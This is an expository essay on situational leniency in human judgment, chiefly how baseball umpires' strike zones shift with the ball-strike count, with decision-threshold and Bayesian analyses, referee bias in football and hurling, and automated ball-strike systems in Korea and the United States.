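# Situational leniency in human judgment and whether AI should reproduce it

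## What situational leniency is and why it matters for machines that judge

In baseball, an umpire behind the catcher rules on every pitch the batter lets go by. The strike zone is an invisible box above home plate that runs from just below the batter's knees to the middle of his torso. If any part of the ball passes through it, the pitch is a strike. Otherwise it is a ball. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let him walk to first base. The running tally, called the count, lists balls first, so 3-0 means three balls and no strikes.

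Early in a turn at bat, umpires call a pitch at the very edge of the strike zone a strike about half the time. They will probably call the same pitch a strike at 3-0 and a ball at 0-2. Green and Daniels (2014), in *What Does it Take to Call a Strike?*, estimated from over a million major-league calls that such a pitch is called a strike 58% of the time with three balls and 31% of the time with two strikes. The rulebook's definition of the zone doesn't mention the count.

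Situational leniency is judging the same conduct or performance more gently because of a circumstance that the written rule does not mention. In baseball, an umpire's leniency helps the batter and hurts the pitcher when the count is 0-2 (no balls and two strikes), and does the reverse at 3-0. Researchers have looked for the same pattern in parole hearings, criminal sentences and examination marks, where it is often harder to tell who, if anyone, is worse off because of the leniency.

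The term "situational leniency" does not imply approval, because the circumstance that affects a decision need not invite sympathy. *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?* (Cho and Lee, 2026) lists studies in which sports officials' decisions varied with a player's race, nationality or fame, with the home crowd, and with the official's own previous decisions.

Korea's top baseball league has used a tracking system to make every ball and strike call since 2024, and Cho and Lee find no sign that the count has affected calls since then. A system trained on umpires' past calls would probably have kept their adjustment for the count. Designers make a choice about leniency in either case, perhaps without noticing.

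### Noise, general softness and permitted discretion

Noise is unwanted scatter among judgments of the same case, with no consistent direction. A single pair of decisions can't distinguish it from leniency. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Pitch Framing* (2017) describes a game in which Brian McCann, the New York Yankees' catcher, complained that the umpire was giving Houston strikes on pitches that he called balls when New York threw them. Two pitches from that game both missed the official strike zone, Houston's barely and New York's by a few inches. The umpire called Houston's a strike and New York's a ball. The pitches also differed in count (1-0 and 1-1) and catcher. Any of these differences may have affected the calls, or the umpire may have been equally likely to call either pitch a strike, in which case the different calls were due to chance. Only rates over many calls can distinguish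 these explanations.

Green and Daniels call an umpire inconsistent when he makes different calls on pitches at the same location, and biased when those differences correlate with something other than location. Bias is a systematic departure from a stated standard, and whether the departure is wrong is a separate question. An umpire who shrinks the strike zone on an 0-2 count is biased if the standard is the rulebook zone, but he may not be if the standard is to get as many calls right as possible, as the pollster Guy Molyneux argued in Baseball Prospectus in 2016.

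The difference between noise and bias is easier to see on a graph. Plotting the chance of a strike call against a pitch's distance from the edge of the zone gives an S-shaped curve. In *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) measure where this curve crosses 50% and how steep it is there. Noise makes the curve less steep, while bias shifts it sideways. Situational leniency is a sideways shift that depends on the circumstances.

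In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) use the word noise more broadly, to include a judge who decides differently in the morning than in the afternoon. But if that judge is reliably more lenient in the morning, the difference has a direction, so it counts as situational leniency.

Situational leniency differs from general softness. Some examiners mark everyone five points high, and some judges give everyone light sentences. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, a digest of the same book, calls such differences between judges' averages "level noise." They are unfair to whoever gets the stern judge, but they don't depend on the circumstances of the case. General softness can be found by comparing judges with each other, while finding situational leniency requires comparing the same judges across circumstances.

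A judge who uses a freedom that the rule itself grants is also not showing situational leniency. *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* (Günther, 2026) describes such a rule in Dutch criminal law. A judge may convict only if the lawful evidence has convinced him, but even then he may decline to convict without departing from the rule.

Green and Daniels take the league to be instructing umpires to call pitches on position alone. Wang, Kamino and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inside Baseball* that the rules also make the plate umpire's judgment final, so in one sense the strike zone is wherever he says it is. But the rule that makes his call final doesn't specify what he should base it on.

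### The decision threshold

Umpires, juries and examiners have to decide without being certain. Their decision threshold is how probable an adverse finding (a strike, guilt, a fail) must be before they make it.

Where the threshold should sit depends on what the mistakes cost. Let a wrong adverse finding cost A and a wrong favourable finding cost B, and let p be the probability that the adverse finding is true. Making the finding has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A, because it is wrong with probability 1 − p. Declining to make it has an expected cost of p × B. The adverse finding is the cheaper course when (1 − p) × A is less than p × B, which rearranges to:

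p > A / (A + B)

The threshold depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other. When they are equally bad, it is one half, the usual reading of the standard of proof in civil cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* gives a ratio of nine to one as plausible for criminal cases, which makes the threshold 0.9. Günther arrives at ten to one for murder by assuming that every three years in prison adds one unit of severity, so a thirty-year sentence scores ten. His threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91, and it would be lower for shoplifting. Legal theorists disagree about whether standards of proof should vary with the charge in this way.

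For example, a train passenger tells a ticket inspector that her ticket is on her phone and the battery has died. Anyone who has not paid owes a penalty fare. Suppose that fining someone who did pay costs £60 in refunds, staff time and ill will, and that letting off someone who did not pay costs £20. The threshold is 60/(60 + 20), or 0.75, so the inspector should fine her only if it is more than 75% likely that she has not paid.

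Some writers object that the formula counts only mistakes and ignores any difference in value between a correct conviction and a correct acquittal. The formula can account for this difference if A and B measure how much worse the wrong finding is than the right one. We cannot work out a judge's threshold by counting the judge's errors, because the ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions also depends on the mix of cases that come to court. For example, a threshold of 0.9 does not produce nine wrongful acquittals for every wrongful conviction.

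Researchers infer thresholds from behaviour instead, which requires assumptions. Green and Daniels calculate that the average umpire must be 64% sure a pitch is a strike before he will call strike three half the time. By the formula, he treats a wrong strike three as about 1.8 times as bad as a wrong ball. But they assume that he judges the probability of a strike from location alone. If he also treats the count as evidence about where the ball went, a threshold of 50% could produce the same calls. Green and Daniels model the count as changing how bad each error seems to the umpire, but they acknowledge in a footnote that one could model it as changing his beliefs instead.

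### Where an apparent effect can come from

A circumstance can change what is probably true, how bad each error would be, or the state of the person judging. Verdicts can also vary with circumstances even when the judging stays the same, because different cases happen to arrive in different circumstances.

The probability that a finding is true depends partly on the base rate, which is how often the finding is true in cases of this kind, before considering the evidence in the present case. Suppose that 5% of the train's passengers travel without paying on an ordinary weekday and 25% on the night of a big football match, and that 20% of non-payers and 2% of payers tell the story about the dead phone. Among 1,000 weekday passengers, 10 non-payers and 19 payers tell it, so someone who tells it is 34% likely not to have paid. Among 1,000 match-night passengers, 50 non-payers and 15 payers tell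 it, so the probability is 77%. With her threshold fixed at 75%, the inspector fines a match-night passenger who tells the story but lets a weekday passenger who tells it go.

Her mistakes do less harm this way than if she treated both nights alike. But on weekdays they all favour people who did not pay, and on match nights they all go against people who did. Those who paid may reasonably object that other people's behaviour is no evidence about them. Economists call this kind of inference statistical discrimination, and Etan Green has told Knowledge at Wharton that the opportunities for it are everywhere. Molyneux's defence of the umpires uses the same reasoning, since only 9% of the pitches they had to call at 0-2 were true strikes, against 58% at 3-0.

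A change in costs shifts the threshold for issuing a fine but leaves the inspector's estimate of guilt the same. On the last train of the night, a wrongful fine might leave a passenger without the money for a taxi home. If that raises A, the cost of a wrongful fine, from £60 to £180, the threshold rises to 0.9. The inspector now lets the match-night passenger off, although she still thinks it 77% likely that he hasn't paid. Similarly, an umpire is reluctant to make the call that ends a turn at bat.

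The cost may be the judge's own. Lee and colleagues cite a study of tennis in which line judges called more close balls "in" once players could have the calls reviewed electronically. The study's explanation was that being overruled is unpleasant. A threshold that moves for that reason still follows the formula, but the players or the public would not necessarily want that cost counted.

A change in the base rate and a change in the consequences of errors look much the same from outside. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) uses the example of someone deciding whether a scowl means anger. He says yes when the scowl is stronger than some criterion, which he will set lower if angry people are common or if missing an angry one is dangerous. In the first case he thinks a given scowl is more likely to mean anger, and in the second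 he needs less certainty to say yes, but other people see only that he now says yes to milder scowls.

The judge's own state is the least defensible of the sources. An inspector at the end of a long shift may excuse the owner of the dead phone because she can't face an argument, or impose a fine because she is cross. Her mood changes neither what probably happened nor what is at stake. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) divides the inputs to a judge's prediction about a defendant into recorded facts, informative things that the records leave out, and irrelevant or barely relevant cues. It puts expressions of remorse in the second group, and demeanour and fatigue in the third. In a courtroom, remorse must be hard to separate from demeanour.

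Finally, the cases may differ. Suppose the inspector's records show that she fines fewer dead-phone passengers in the morning. She may be kinder before lunch, or morning passengers may more often have a paper receipt, which she looks at but her records omit. If the receipts explain the pattern, she treats like cases alike all day, and the apparent leniency comes from differences between morning and later passengers. Mike Fast, a baseball analyst, raised this possibility about umpires in a comment on The Hardball Times' *The Compassionate Umpire* (2010). The umpire rules only on pitches that the batter chose not to swing at, and a batter with two strikes lets a close pitch go only if he thinks it looks like a ball. To rule out such differences between cases, a researcher needs cases that arrive in an order nobody chose, or a record of everything the judge saw.

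### Three options for a designer

Someone building a machine to replace human judges can make it apply the written rule, make it copy the judges, or ask whoever has the authority to revise the rule. Major League Baseball tried all three in the seven years that Wang and colleagues trace. In 2019 the league programmed its tracking system with the rulebook's three-dimensional strike zone. Players disliked the result because curveballs that clipped the zone now counted as strikes, which umpires had rarely called. The league then flattened the zone and moved it back towards the middle of the plate until it matched the umpires' habits more closely. It also tried several heights for the top and bottom edges and watched how each affected strikeouts and walks, because it thought fans wanted more action.

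Speed cameras are a more familiar example of machines copying human leniency. Many fine drivers only when they are several miles an hour over the posted limit. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to measurement error and partly to custom, since police officers generally don't ticket a driver for going one mile an hour over.

A written rule is easiest for a machine to apply when the machine can measure what the rule is about. When a tracking system locates a ball to within a fraction of an inch, the probability of a strike is close to 0 or 1 for nearly every pitch, so base rates and thresholds hardly affect the call. No instrument measures guilt or the merit of an essay in that way. A system that judges those has only a probability, so it needs a threshold, and the written rule seldom gives one as a number. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, writing about tools that predict reoffending, call the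 choice of threshold normative rather than empirical, because data can show how many errors of each kind a threshold will produce but not which mix is acceptable.

A model trained on human decisions copies them by default. Training adjusts a model until its outputs come as close as possible to a target. For the tools that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, the target is an event, such as a new arrest. When the target is instead a record of what human judges decided, the model scores best by deciding as they did. Developers then usually test it on more human decisions, so any departure from the judges counts as an error, even if it corrects one of their mistakes. Old decisions are also plentiful and cheap, whereas revising a rule requires someone with the authority to do it.

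A model trained on past calls may not copy the umpires exactly, either. Suppose the count is among its inputs and it always gives the more likely call. On the edge pitch, it would call a strike every time in the situation where umpires do so 58% of the time, and a ball every time in the situation where they call a strike 31% of the time. This removes the noise but turns the leniency into a fixed rule. Without the count as an input, the model would apply something like the umpires' average zone, unless it could work out the count from other inputs, such as the type of pitch.

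Wang and colleagues argue that once a learned model enforces a rule, the model is in practice the rule. Its makers may not know what rule they have made. The records contain the umpires' calls but not their reasons, so a model trained on them learns leniency that came from a sound estimate of the base rate in the same way as leniency that came from fear of the crowd. Reward inference, which tries to work out what people value from their choices, has to start from records like these, and so does any argument that a particular instance of leniency was equity or mercy and should be kept.

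## Baseball umpires and the ball-strike count

A batter's turn also ends if he hits the ball into play, and a swing and a miss is a strike wherever the ball went. A pitch he doesn't swing at is called a taken pitch. A typical major-league fastball takes about 450 milliseconds to reach home plate and is above it for about 10 milliseconds (Flannagan, Mills and Goldstone, 2024, *The psychophysics of home plate umpire calls*).

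The count changes what the pitcher and the batter do. At 0-2 the pitcher can miss the zone three times without giving up a walk, so he usually throws outside it and hopes the batter will swing. The batter is one strike from being out and swings at anything close. At 3-0 one more ball gives the batter a walk, so the pitcher aims for the zone, and the batter rarely swings. At 3-2, known as a full count, any call on a taken pitch ends the batter's turn.

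The count also shows whether the batter or the pitcher has the advantage. Weighted on-base average (wOBA) scores each result of a batter's turn by how much it usually adds to the team's runs, with an out scoring zero. Guy Molyneux, the pollster who defended the umpires in Baseball Prospectus, gives an average wOBA of .317 for batters at the start of a turn, .638 for those who reach 3-0 and .200 for those who fall to 0-2.

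### How far the zone moves

Fans had long suspected that umpires called a different zone at different counts. They could check once PITCHf/x, a camera system that records where each pitch crosses the plate, was running in every major-league ballpark. In a 2010 article in The Hardball Times, John Walsh divided the area around the strike zone into small boxes and calculated the share of taken pitches in each box that umpires had called strikes. He then drew a line through the boxes where the share was 50% and measured the area inside it, which is the called strike zone. For right-handed batters, the zone was 3.09 square feet over all counts, 3.52 at 3-0 and 2.42 at 0-2. It was therefore 45% larger at 3-0, which favors the batter, than at 0-2, which favors the pitcher.

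Walsh also gave each count a value in runs and found that the called zone grew fairly steadily with the batter's advantage. The full count, and to a lesser degree 3-1, didn't fit the trend, and he had no good explanation for either. His method was rough because he used average heights for the top and bottom of the zone and had relatively few pitches at 3-0 and 0-2. Readers pointed out that pitchers throw more curveballs at 0-2 and that umpires find curveballs harder to call. Walsh replied that he had taken a quick look at pitch types and found no big effect.

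Later work removed most of the doubt that the effect is real. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Pitch Framing* estimates the effect of the count on 308,388 close pitches from 2014, holding constant the pitch's location and the identity of the batter, pitcher and catcher. The count still mattered, about as much as the difference between catchers who are good and bad at making a pitch look like a strike. A version of the model that let each umpire respond to the count and the catcher in his own way predicted the next season's calls slightly worse than one that assumed they all respond alike. There is therefore little sign here that umpires differ much in how they adjust the strike zone, although they differ a good deal in how large a zone they call.

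Green and Daniels analyzed 1.03 million calls that 75 umpires made from 2009 to 2011. They estimated how often each umpire called a strike at every location in ordinary circumstances, meaning fewer than three balls, fewer than two strikes and no call on the previous pitch. A borderline pitch is one that the umpire would ordinarily call a strike half the time. The chance of a strike on such a pitch fell to 31% with two strikes and rose to 58% with three balls. With a full count, the two adjustments partly offset each other, and the chance fell by about 13 percentage points.

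The umpires also disliked calling two strikes in a row. A called strike on the previous pitch lowered the chance of another by 17 percentage points, while a called ball made almost no difference. Green and Daniels calculate that all these effects together reverse about 1% of calls. Almost once a game, a batter who should have been out on a called third strike kept batting, and his turn ended some other way.

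On average, the umpires had to be 64% sure a pitch was a strike before calling strike three. Even the least affected umpire in the sample had to be 55% sure, so the leniency isn't limited to a few individuals.

Green and Daniels also looked at calls that umpires have to make in a hurry. When the batter has three balls and a runner is on first base, ball four sends the runner safely to second. After a strike, the catcher may have to throw the ball to stop him stealing the base, so he needs the call immediately. This happens on about 2% of calls, and the two-strike effect was stronger on them than in other three-ball counts. If umpires were deliberately avoiding calling strike three, having less time to think should have weakened the effect. Green and Daniels concluded that it comes from snap judgment.

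### Compassion, reluctance or guessing

Walsh's explanation was that umpires "can't help pulling for the underdog," though he said he was only half serious and that any such sympathy was subconscious. If he is right, the called strike zone should grow with the batter's advantage. A ball should widen it about as much as a strike narrows it, since both change the batter's prospects about equally. The zone should be large at 3-1, where batters average .480.

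Another explanation is that umpires don't want to decide the outcome themselves. Omission bias is the tendency to blame people less for harm they allow than for the same harm when they cause it. Joe Minnich commented on Walsh's article that the economist Tobias Moskowitz had given a talk applying this idea to umpires. Wrongly calling strike three puts the batter out, while wrongly withholding it lets the players carry on. Green and Daniels leaned towards this explanation in 2014, when they described three-ball and two-strike calls as pivotal. If it is right, the strike zone should change only when a call could end the batter's turn. The first strike should make no difference, and the zone should return to its ordinary size at a full count, where either call ends the turn.

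Molyneux proposed that umpires are simply guessing well. They can't see exactly where a close pitch went, but they know what pitchers and batters tend to do at each count, so they lean towards the call that is more often right. This is Bayesian reasoning, which combines prior expectations with new evidence. If this explanation is right, the called zone should follow the share of taken pitches that really are strikes, and umpires who adjust to the count should make fewer mistakes than those who don't.

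Molyneux assembled the figures below, mostly from pitches thrown between 2010 and 2015. The last column is his estimate of how accurate umpires would be if they called pitches on every count the way they call the first pitch.

| Count | Taken pitches truly in the zone | Called zone, sq ft | Batters' wOBA | Calls correct | Calls correct with first-pitch zone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
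| 0-0 | 44% | 3.49 | .317 | 86% | 86% |
| 0-1 | 23% | 2.89 | .267 | 89% | 86% |
| 0-2 | 9% | 2.39 | .200 | 94% | 85% |
| 1-0 | 39% | 3.52 | .364 | 85% | 86% |
| 1-1 | 25% | 3.07 | .301 | 88% | 86% |
| 1-2 | 12% | 2.43 | .228 | 92% | 85% |
| 2-0 | 42% | 3.63 | .447 | 85% | 86% |
| 2-1 | 27% | 3.21 | .360 | 86% | 86% |
| 2-2 | 15% | 2.88 | .277 | 91% | 86% |
| 3-0 | 58% | 3.73 | .638 | 87% | 86% |
| 3-1 | 36% | 3.36 | .480 | 86% | 86% |
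| 3-2 | 20% | 2.97 | .389 | 89% | 86% |

Reluctance to make the deciding call explains these figures poorly. The zone shrinks by 0.60 square feet after the first strike, when another strike still can't end the at-bat, but by only 0.50 after the second, when it can. Going from 2-0 to 3-0 makes a walk possible on the next pitch, but it widens the zone no more than going from 1-0 to 2-0 does. Minnich reported that Moskowitz found the zone returns to roughly its first-pitch size at a full count. In Molyneux's figures, the full-count zone is 15% smaller than the first-pitch zone, which agrees better with the 13-point drop in Green and Daniels.

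In a footnote, Green and Daniels report another result that reluctance can't easily explain. Umpires called extra strikes in three-ball counts only on the first pitch after the third ball. If the batter swung at that pitch or took it for a strike, umpires no longer favoured strikes on the pitches that followed. Ball four would still have ended the turn on those pitches, but the share of true strikes falls sharply when a strike moves the count from 3-0 to 3-1, and again from 3-1 to 3-2.

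The compassion explanation does better. Across the twelve counts, the size of the zone has a correlation of .81 with batters' wOBA and .95 with the share of true strikes. With twelve data points and two explanations that mostly predict the same thing, I don't expect that gap to persuade anyone, and Molyneux agrees that it doesn't settle the matter.

The 3-1 count separates the explanations better. The batter has a large advantage, so a compassionate umpire should help the pitcher, but the called zone and the share of true strikes are both slightly smaller than on the first pitch. Each strike also shrinks the zone a lot, while each ball widens it only a little. The share of true strikes follows the same pattern, but wOBA responds about equally to both. Molyneux adds that umpires call a larger zone as the batting team makes more outs, which hurts the team in trouble.

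His accuracy estimates are easy to reproduce. On first pitches, umpires call about 87% of true strikes and 85% of true balls correctly. At 0-2, where 9% of taken pitches are strikes, those rates would make about 85% of calls correct (0.09 × 87% + 0.91 × 85%). Umpires actually get 94% right at that count because they call 97% of the balls correctly, which more than offsets missing 37% of the strikes.

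The adjustment also changes which side the mistakes hurt. On 100 taken pitches at 0-2, an umpire with a fixed zone would make about 15 mistakes, and 14 of them would favour the pitcher. Real umpires make about six, split almost evenly between the two sides.

These gains come almost entirely from counts with strikes on the batter. At 1-0 and 2-0 a fixed zone would do about a point better than the umpires, and at 3-0 about as well. Accuracy is therefore a strong defence of the small zone at 0-2 but a weak one of the large zone at 3-0. The estimates also assume that pitches are equally hard to judge at every count. A commenter on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog plotted the taken pitches and found that they cluster in the middle of the zone at 3-0 and form a ring around it at 0-2. Brian Mills, who had supplied Molyneux's data, replied that the zone still changes with the count among pitches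 at the same location.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule is simplest in the form of odds:

odds of a strike after seeing the pitch = odds before seeing it × strength of the evidence

The strength of the evidence is the probability that the pitch would look this way if it were a strike, divided by the probability that it would look this way if it were a ball. By the threshold formula given earlier, an umpire who thinks that wrongly calling a strike is as bad as wrongly calling a ball should call a strike when, after seeing the pitch, the odds that it was a strike are better than even.

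It is reasonable to start by assuming that a wrong strike and a wrong ball are equally bad. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Pitch Framing* calculates how many runs a team can expect to give up after a ball and after a strike at each count. The difference is 0.06 runs on the first pitch, 0.10 at 0-2, 0.33 at 3-1 and 0.54 at a full count. A wrong strike lowers the batting team's expected runs by that amount, and a wrong ball raises them by the same amount. Mistakes therefore matter much more at some counts than at others, but an umpire who considers only runs never has a reason to prefer one mistake to the other.

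At 3-0, 58% of taken pitches are strikes, so the odds of a strike before the umpire sees the pitch are 58 to 42. He should call a strike if what he sees is more than 42/58, or about 0.7, times as likely with a strike as with a ball. This means he can call a strike even if the pitch looked slightly more like a ball. At 0-2 the odds are 9 to 91, so what he sees must be more than 91/9, or about 10, times as likely with a strike as with a ball.

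Suppose a pitch looks twice as much like a strike as like a ball. At 3-0 the odds of a strike are 2 × 58/42, a probability of 73%. At 0-2 they are 2 × 9/91, or 17%. An umpire trying only to be right would call the first pitch a strike and the second a ball, although they looked identical to him.

This example exaggerates the adjustment that umpires should make on close pitches. The 58% and 9% are strike rates for all taken pitches, many of which are nowhere near the edge of the strike zone. Of 100 taken pitches at 0-2, 9 are strikes and 91 are balls. If 60 of those balls are obvious, a close-looking pitch comes from the remaining 9 strikes and 31 balls, and the evidence needed falls from 10 to about 3.4. At 3-0, removing 40 obvious strikes and 27 obvious balls leaves 18 strikes and 15 balls, which raises the evidence needed from 0.7 to 0.8. The numbers of obvious pitches are invented, but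 any realistic numbers would bring the evidence needed at the two counts closer together.

Green and Daniels's 64% figure allows a rough estimate of how far umpires actually adjust. If a pitch that is ordinarily 64% likely to be a strike becomes a toss-up with two strikes, the odds have fallen by a factor of 64/36, or about 1.8. The rates for all taken pitches imply that the odds fall by a factor of 3 to 8 from the first pitch to a two-strike count, depending on the number of balls. Either close pitches differ much less between counts than other pitches do, or umpires adjust less than they should.

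### When the location is known exactly

The odds form of Bayes' rule shows why the count stops mattering once a camera measures the location without error. The likelihood ratio for a strike is then infinite if the ball touched the zone and zero if it missed. Multiplying the prior odds by either value makes the call certain, whether those odds were 58 to 42 or 9 to 91.

Between a perfect camera and a human eye, the size of the adjustment depends on how blurred the view is. Let x be how many inches inside the edge the ball crossed, with negative numbers for a miss. The umpire perceives x plus a random error, which follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose that near the edge, taken pitches become more common towards the outside, in proportion to e^(−kx). Combining the two by Bayes' rule gives a bell curve for the true location, centred kσ² inches further out than the pitch appeared.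 To be better than even odds for a strike, the pitch has to look at least that far inside. So an umpire who wants to be right will move the edge of his zone inwards by:

shift = k × σ²

If σ is zero, the shift is zero. If k is 0.2, meaning that pitches become about 22% more common with each inch outwards, a typical error (σ) of three inches produces a shift of 1.8 inches, an error of one inch produces a shift of 0.2 inches, and an error of a tenth of an inch produces a shift of 0.002 inches.

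The value of k is made up, but a shift of nearly two inches is about the right size. The called zone in Molyneux's table shrinks from 3.49 square feet on the first pitch to 2.39 at 0-2. If the zone were a square, each edge would have moved inwards by about 1.9 inches. Measuring k at each count from the pitch data would test the Bayesian account better than the shares Molyneux used, because k depends only on pitches near the edge.

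*Challenge or Pass?* (Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar model to work out when major-league players should ask the tracking system to review a call. It estimates a typical error of up to 2.9 inches for batters and 1.8 inches for catchers and pitchers, though some of this may be error in deciding rather than in seeing. In one example, Starling Marte of the Kansas City Royals took a called third strike on a full count and didn't challenge it. The tracking data put the pitch 2.4 inches outside the zone, so the system would have overturned the call at any count. But a batter who perceived the pitch exactly there should still have thought it only 39% likely that the umpire was wrong, because most full-count pitches that umpires call strikes are strikes.

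The count effect disappeared in Korea when a machine took over the calls. Lee and colleagues found that it remained in 2026 in the United States, where umpires still make the first call.

### What the Bayesian account leaves unexplained

Green and Daniels came to accept the Bayesian interpretation. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Green said that umpires accept bias in exchange for accuracy and that the batter's decision not to swing is also evidence. In a later paper, he and Daniels concluded that umpires have accurate expectations for each situation and combine them with what they see in roughly the way Bayes' rule requires. Gelman quotes this conclusion in *Chris Moore, Guy Molyneux, Etan Green, and David Daniels on Bayesian umpires* and points out that Moore had made the theoretical argument some years earlier.

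The Bayesian reading is also consistent with the result on time pressure. An umpire who has to rush probably sees the pitch less clearly, so by the formula above he should rely more on the count. But the hurried calls all come with a runner on first base, when pitchers may throw differently and a walk helps the batting team more, so they aren't a clean test of this explanation.

The 17-point drop after a called strike is harder to interpret. Among pitches thrown with fewer than two strikes, one that follows a called strike always comes at a one-strike count. Green and Daniels compared these pitches with a baseline that consists mostly of first pitches, so some of the drop probably comes from the ordinary effect of the count. The rest may come from the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue reported that mistake in 2016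 among umpires, loan officers and asylum judges.

Seeing pitches more accurately should shrink the adjustment quickly, since halving the error cuts the shift to a quarter. Flannagan and colleagues tested something close to this with three million calls from 2008 to 2015, while the league was monitoring and training its umpires. The umpires became more consistent, and their zone moved closer to the rulebook's. The count's effect on the zone's width fell moderately, but its effect on height hardly changed. Pitchers may have changed where they threw over those years, which would complicate this comparison. Umpires also called a slightly larger zone for the home team's pitchers, and that didn't diminish at all. Knowing that the pitcher is at home seems unlikely to help an umpire judge a pitch's location.

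Expectations may also change what an umpire sees, rather than how he weighs it afterwards. Kapons and Kelly, who studied stock analysts and economic forecasters as well as umpires, argue that prior beliefs bias people by shaping how they interpret the evidence. In Columbia Business School's *eyeballing experts*, a researcher named Kim similarly says that umpires are more likely to see a strike when they expect one from a pitcher with a reputation for throwing them. He says umpires favour these pitchers more in critical situations, where deliberate favouritism would attract the most attention. Such an umpire could count his expectations twice, in what he sees and in what he decides.

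Finally, good guesses don't show that umpires are trying to guess. Molyneux himself suspects that the process is mostly unconscious and that umpires use the catcher's glove as a marker, since catchers hold it near the edge of the zone when the pitcher is ahead. He also points out that a young umpire who called the same zone at every count would hear constant complaints about strikes at 0-2, and video would prove those complaints right. Umpires could learn to adjust from the complaints, without knowing how often pitches at 0-2 are strikes.

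### Crowds and scores in other sports

In other sports, officials respond to circumstances that carry little or no information about what happened. Football referees add time at the end of a match to make up for injuries and other delays. Garicano, Palacios-Huerta and Prendergast (2005), which Cho and Lee cite as evidence of the influence of home crowds, found that Spanish referees added more time to close matches when the home team was a goal behind than when it was a goal ahead. A winning team has a reason to waste time, which would justify adding more, but that applies to both teams, so the home team's need for a goal is not a reason to think that more time was lost.

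Matches without spectators let researchers separate the crowd's influence from other effects of playing at home. When the pandemic closed stadiums in 2020, several research groups found that referees' tendency to give visiting teams more yellow cards than home teams weakened. Video review seems to help less than removing the crowd. Lee and colleagues cite studies in which it reduced football referees' home bias without eliminating it.

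The score matters too. Considine and Eakins (2024), in *Hurling referees as judges*, recorded every decision in the 34 matches of Ireland's 2022 senior hurling championship. Referees in hurling, a fast field game played with sticks, have wide freedom to decide what counts as a foul. When one team was ahead, 58% of free shots for fouls went to the team behind. The officials on the sidelines, who judge whether the ball went out and who touched it last, gave 218 decisions to the team behind and 220 to the team ahead. As with the tracking system, there was no leniency where the facts were easy to see. The comparison is imperfect because a team protecting a lead may commit more fouls.

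The referees favoured the losing team more when it was further behind. Its share of free shots exceeded the winning team's by 6 percentage points when the gap was a single point and by 18 when it was more than six. If the referees had been afraid of deciding the match, they should have favoured the losing team most when the score was close. The pattern looks more like Walsh's compassion, or a wish to keep the match competitive. One referee, Jimmy Cooney, has described doing something similar in a 1998 semi-final. He was about to send off an Offaly player but let him stay after seeing on the scoreboard that Offaly were nine points behind. He later said that he had been wrong.

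A study by Price, Remer and Stone, cited by Considine and Eakins, found that basketball referees also appear to favour the team that is behind. The suggested motive is commercial, since close games keep people watching. Near the end of a game, though, reluctance to intervene may matter more. According to Minnich's account of Moskowitz's research, referees call fewer light fouls and travelling violations (taking too many steps with the ball) as time runs out, but call balls out of bounds and expired shot clocks at the same rate. Players may also commit fewer fouls when one could lose them the game. The league publishes its own review of the calls and non-calls in the last two minutes, which makes it possible to check whether players commit fewer fouls or referees call fewer of the fouls committed.

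## Automated ball and strike calls in Korea and the United States

The Automated Ball-Strike System (ABS) tracks each pitch with cameras and compares its location with a strike zone set for the batter. Major League Baseball's version uses Hawk-Eye, which tennis tournaments use to review line calls. Hawk-Eye already supplied the league's pitch data, according to the *ABS Dashboard* on Baseball Savant, the league's statistics site. In Korea's top league, the system calls every pitch. In Major League Baseball, umpires still do, but since the start of the 2026 season players have been able to appeal a limited number of calls to the system.

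### Writing a rule that a machine can apply

Before ABS, American baseball had three strike zones at once. The rulebook zone ran from just below the batter's kneecap to midway between his shoulders and the top of his trousers, measured as he stood ready to swing. The league graded umpires against a second zone. *ABS Challenge Strike Zone Comparison*, a briefing from the players' union (MLBPA), puts the top of that zone one and a half ball widths above the belt buckle and the bottom at the hollow beneath the back knee, with an inch of tolerance at each. The zone umpires actually called was roughly an oval and changed size with the count.

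A camera system needs one strike zone with exact edges. Major League Baseball chose a flat, upright rectangle above the middle of home plate, as wide as the plate and scaled to the batter's standing height. Korea's league defined its zone differently.

| | Top | Bottom | Width | Where the ball must cross it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American ABS zone, 2026 | 53.5% of height | 27% of height | 17 in (43.2 cm) | Middle of the plate |
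| Korean ABS zone, 2024 | 56.35% of height | 27.64% of height | 18.6 in (47.2 cm) | Middle and back of the plate |

For a six-foot batter, the American rectangle is 17 inches wide and about 19 inches high, an area of about 324 square inches. A pitch is a strike if any part of the ball touches the rectangle, and a baseball is about 2.9 inches across, so the centre of the ball can pass anywhere in an area of about 437 square inches and still be a strike. Because the zone depends on standing height, a batter can't shrink it by crouching. A player measured as shorter than he is would get a smaller zone, so the league has independent testers measure players without their shoes and checks the results with a biomechanical analysis.

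The three-dimensional zone that the league tried first was closer to the rulebook, but some of its strikes looked like balls to everyone watching. Home plate is 17 inches from front to back. Suppose a slow curveball falls at an angle of ten degrees. It drops three inches as it crosses the plate, so it can touch the zone at one end and miss it at the other. If it clips the bottom of the zone at the front, it is a strike by the rulebook, but it will be about nine inches lower when it reaches a catcher's glove three feet behind the plate.

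The league's guide, *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System* (2026), describes a similar failure with a flat zone at the front of the plate. That zone counted slow curveballs that landed in the dirt as strikes, calls that "no one who watches baseball would agree" with, so the league moved it back to the middle of the plate. When a reader of Ben Clemens's FanGraphs article *The Strike Zone Is Shrinking. Here's How* asked why the league had given up the three-dimensional zone, another replied, "Because it was never called that way."

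ABS is designed to use the same strike zone at every count, whereas umpires adjust theirs, according to the MLBPA's briefing for players.

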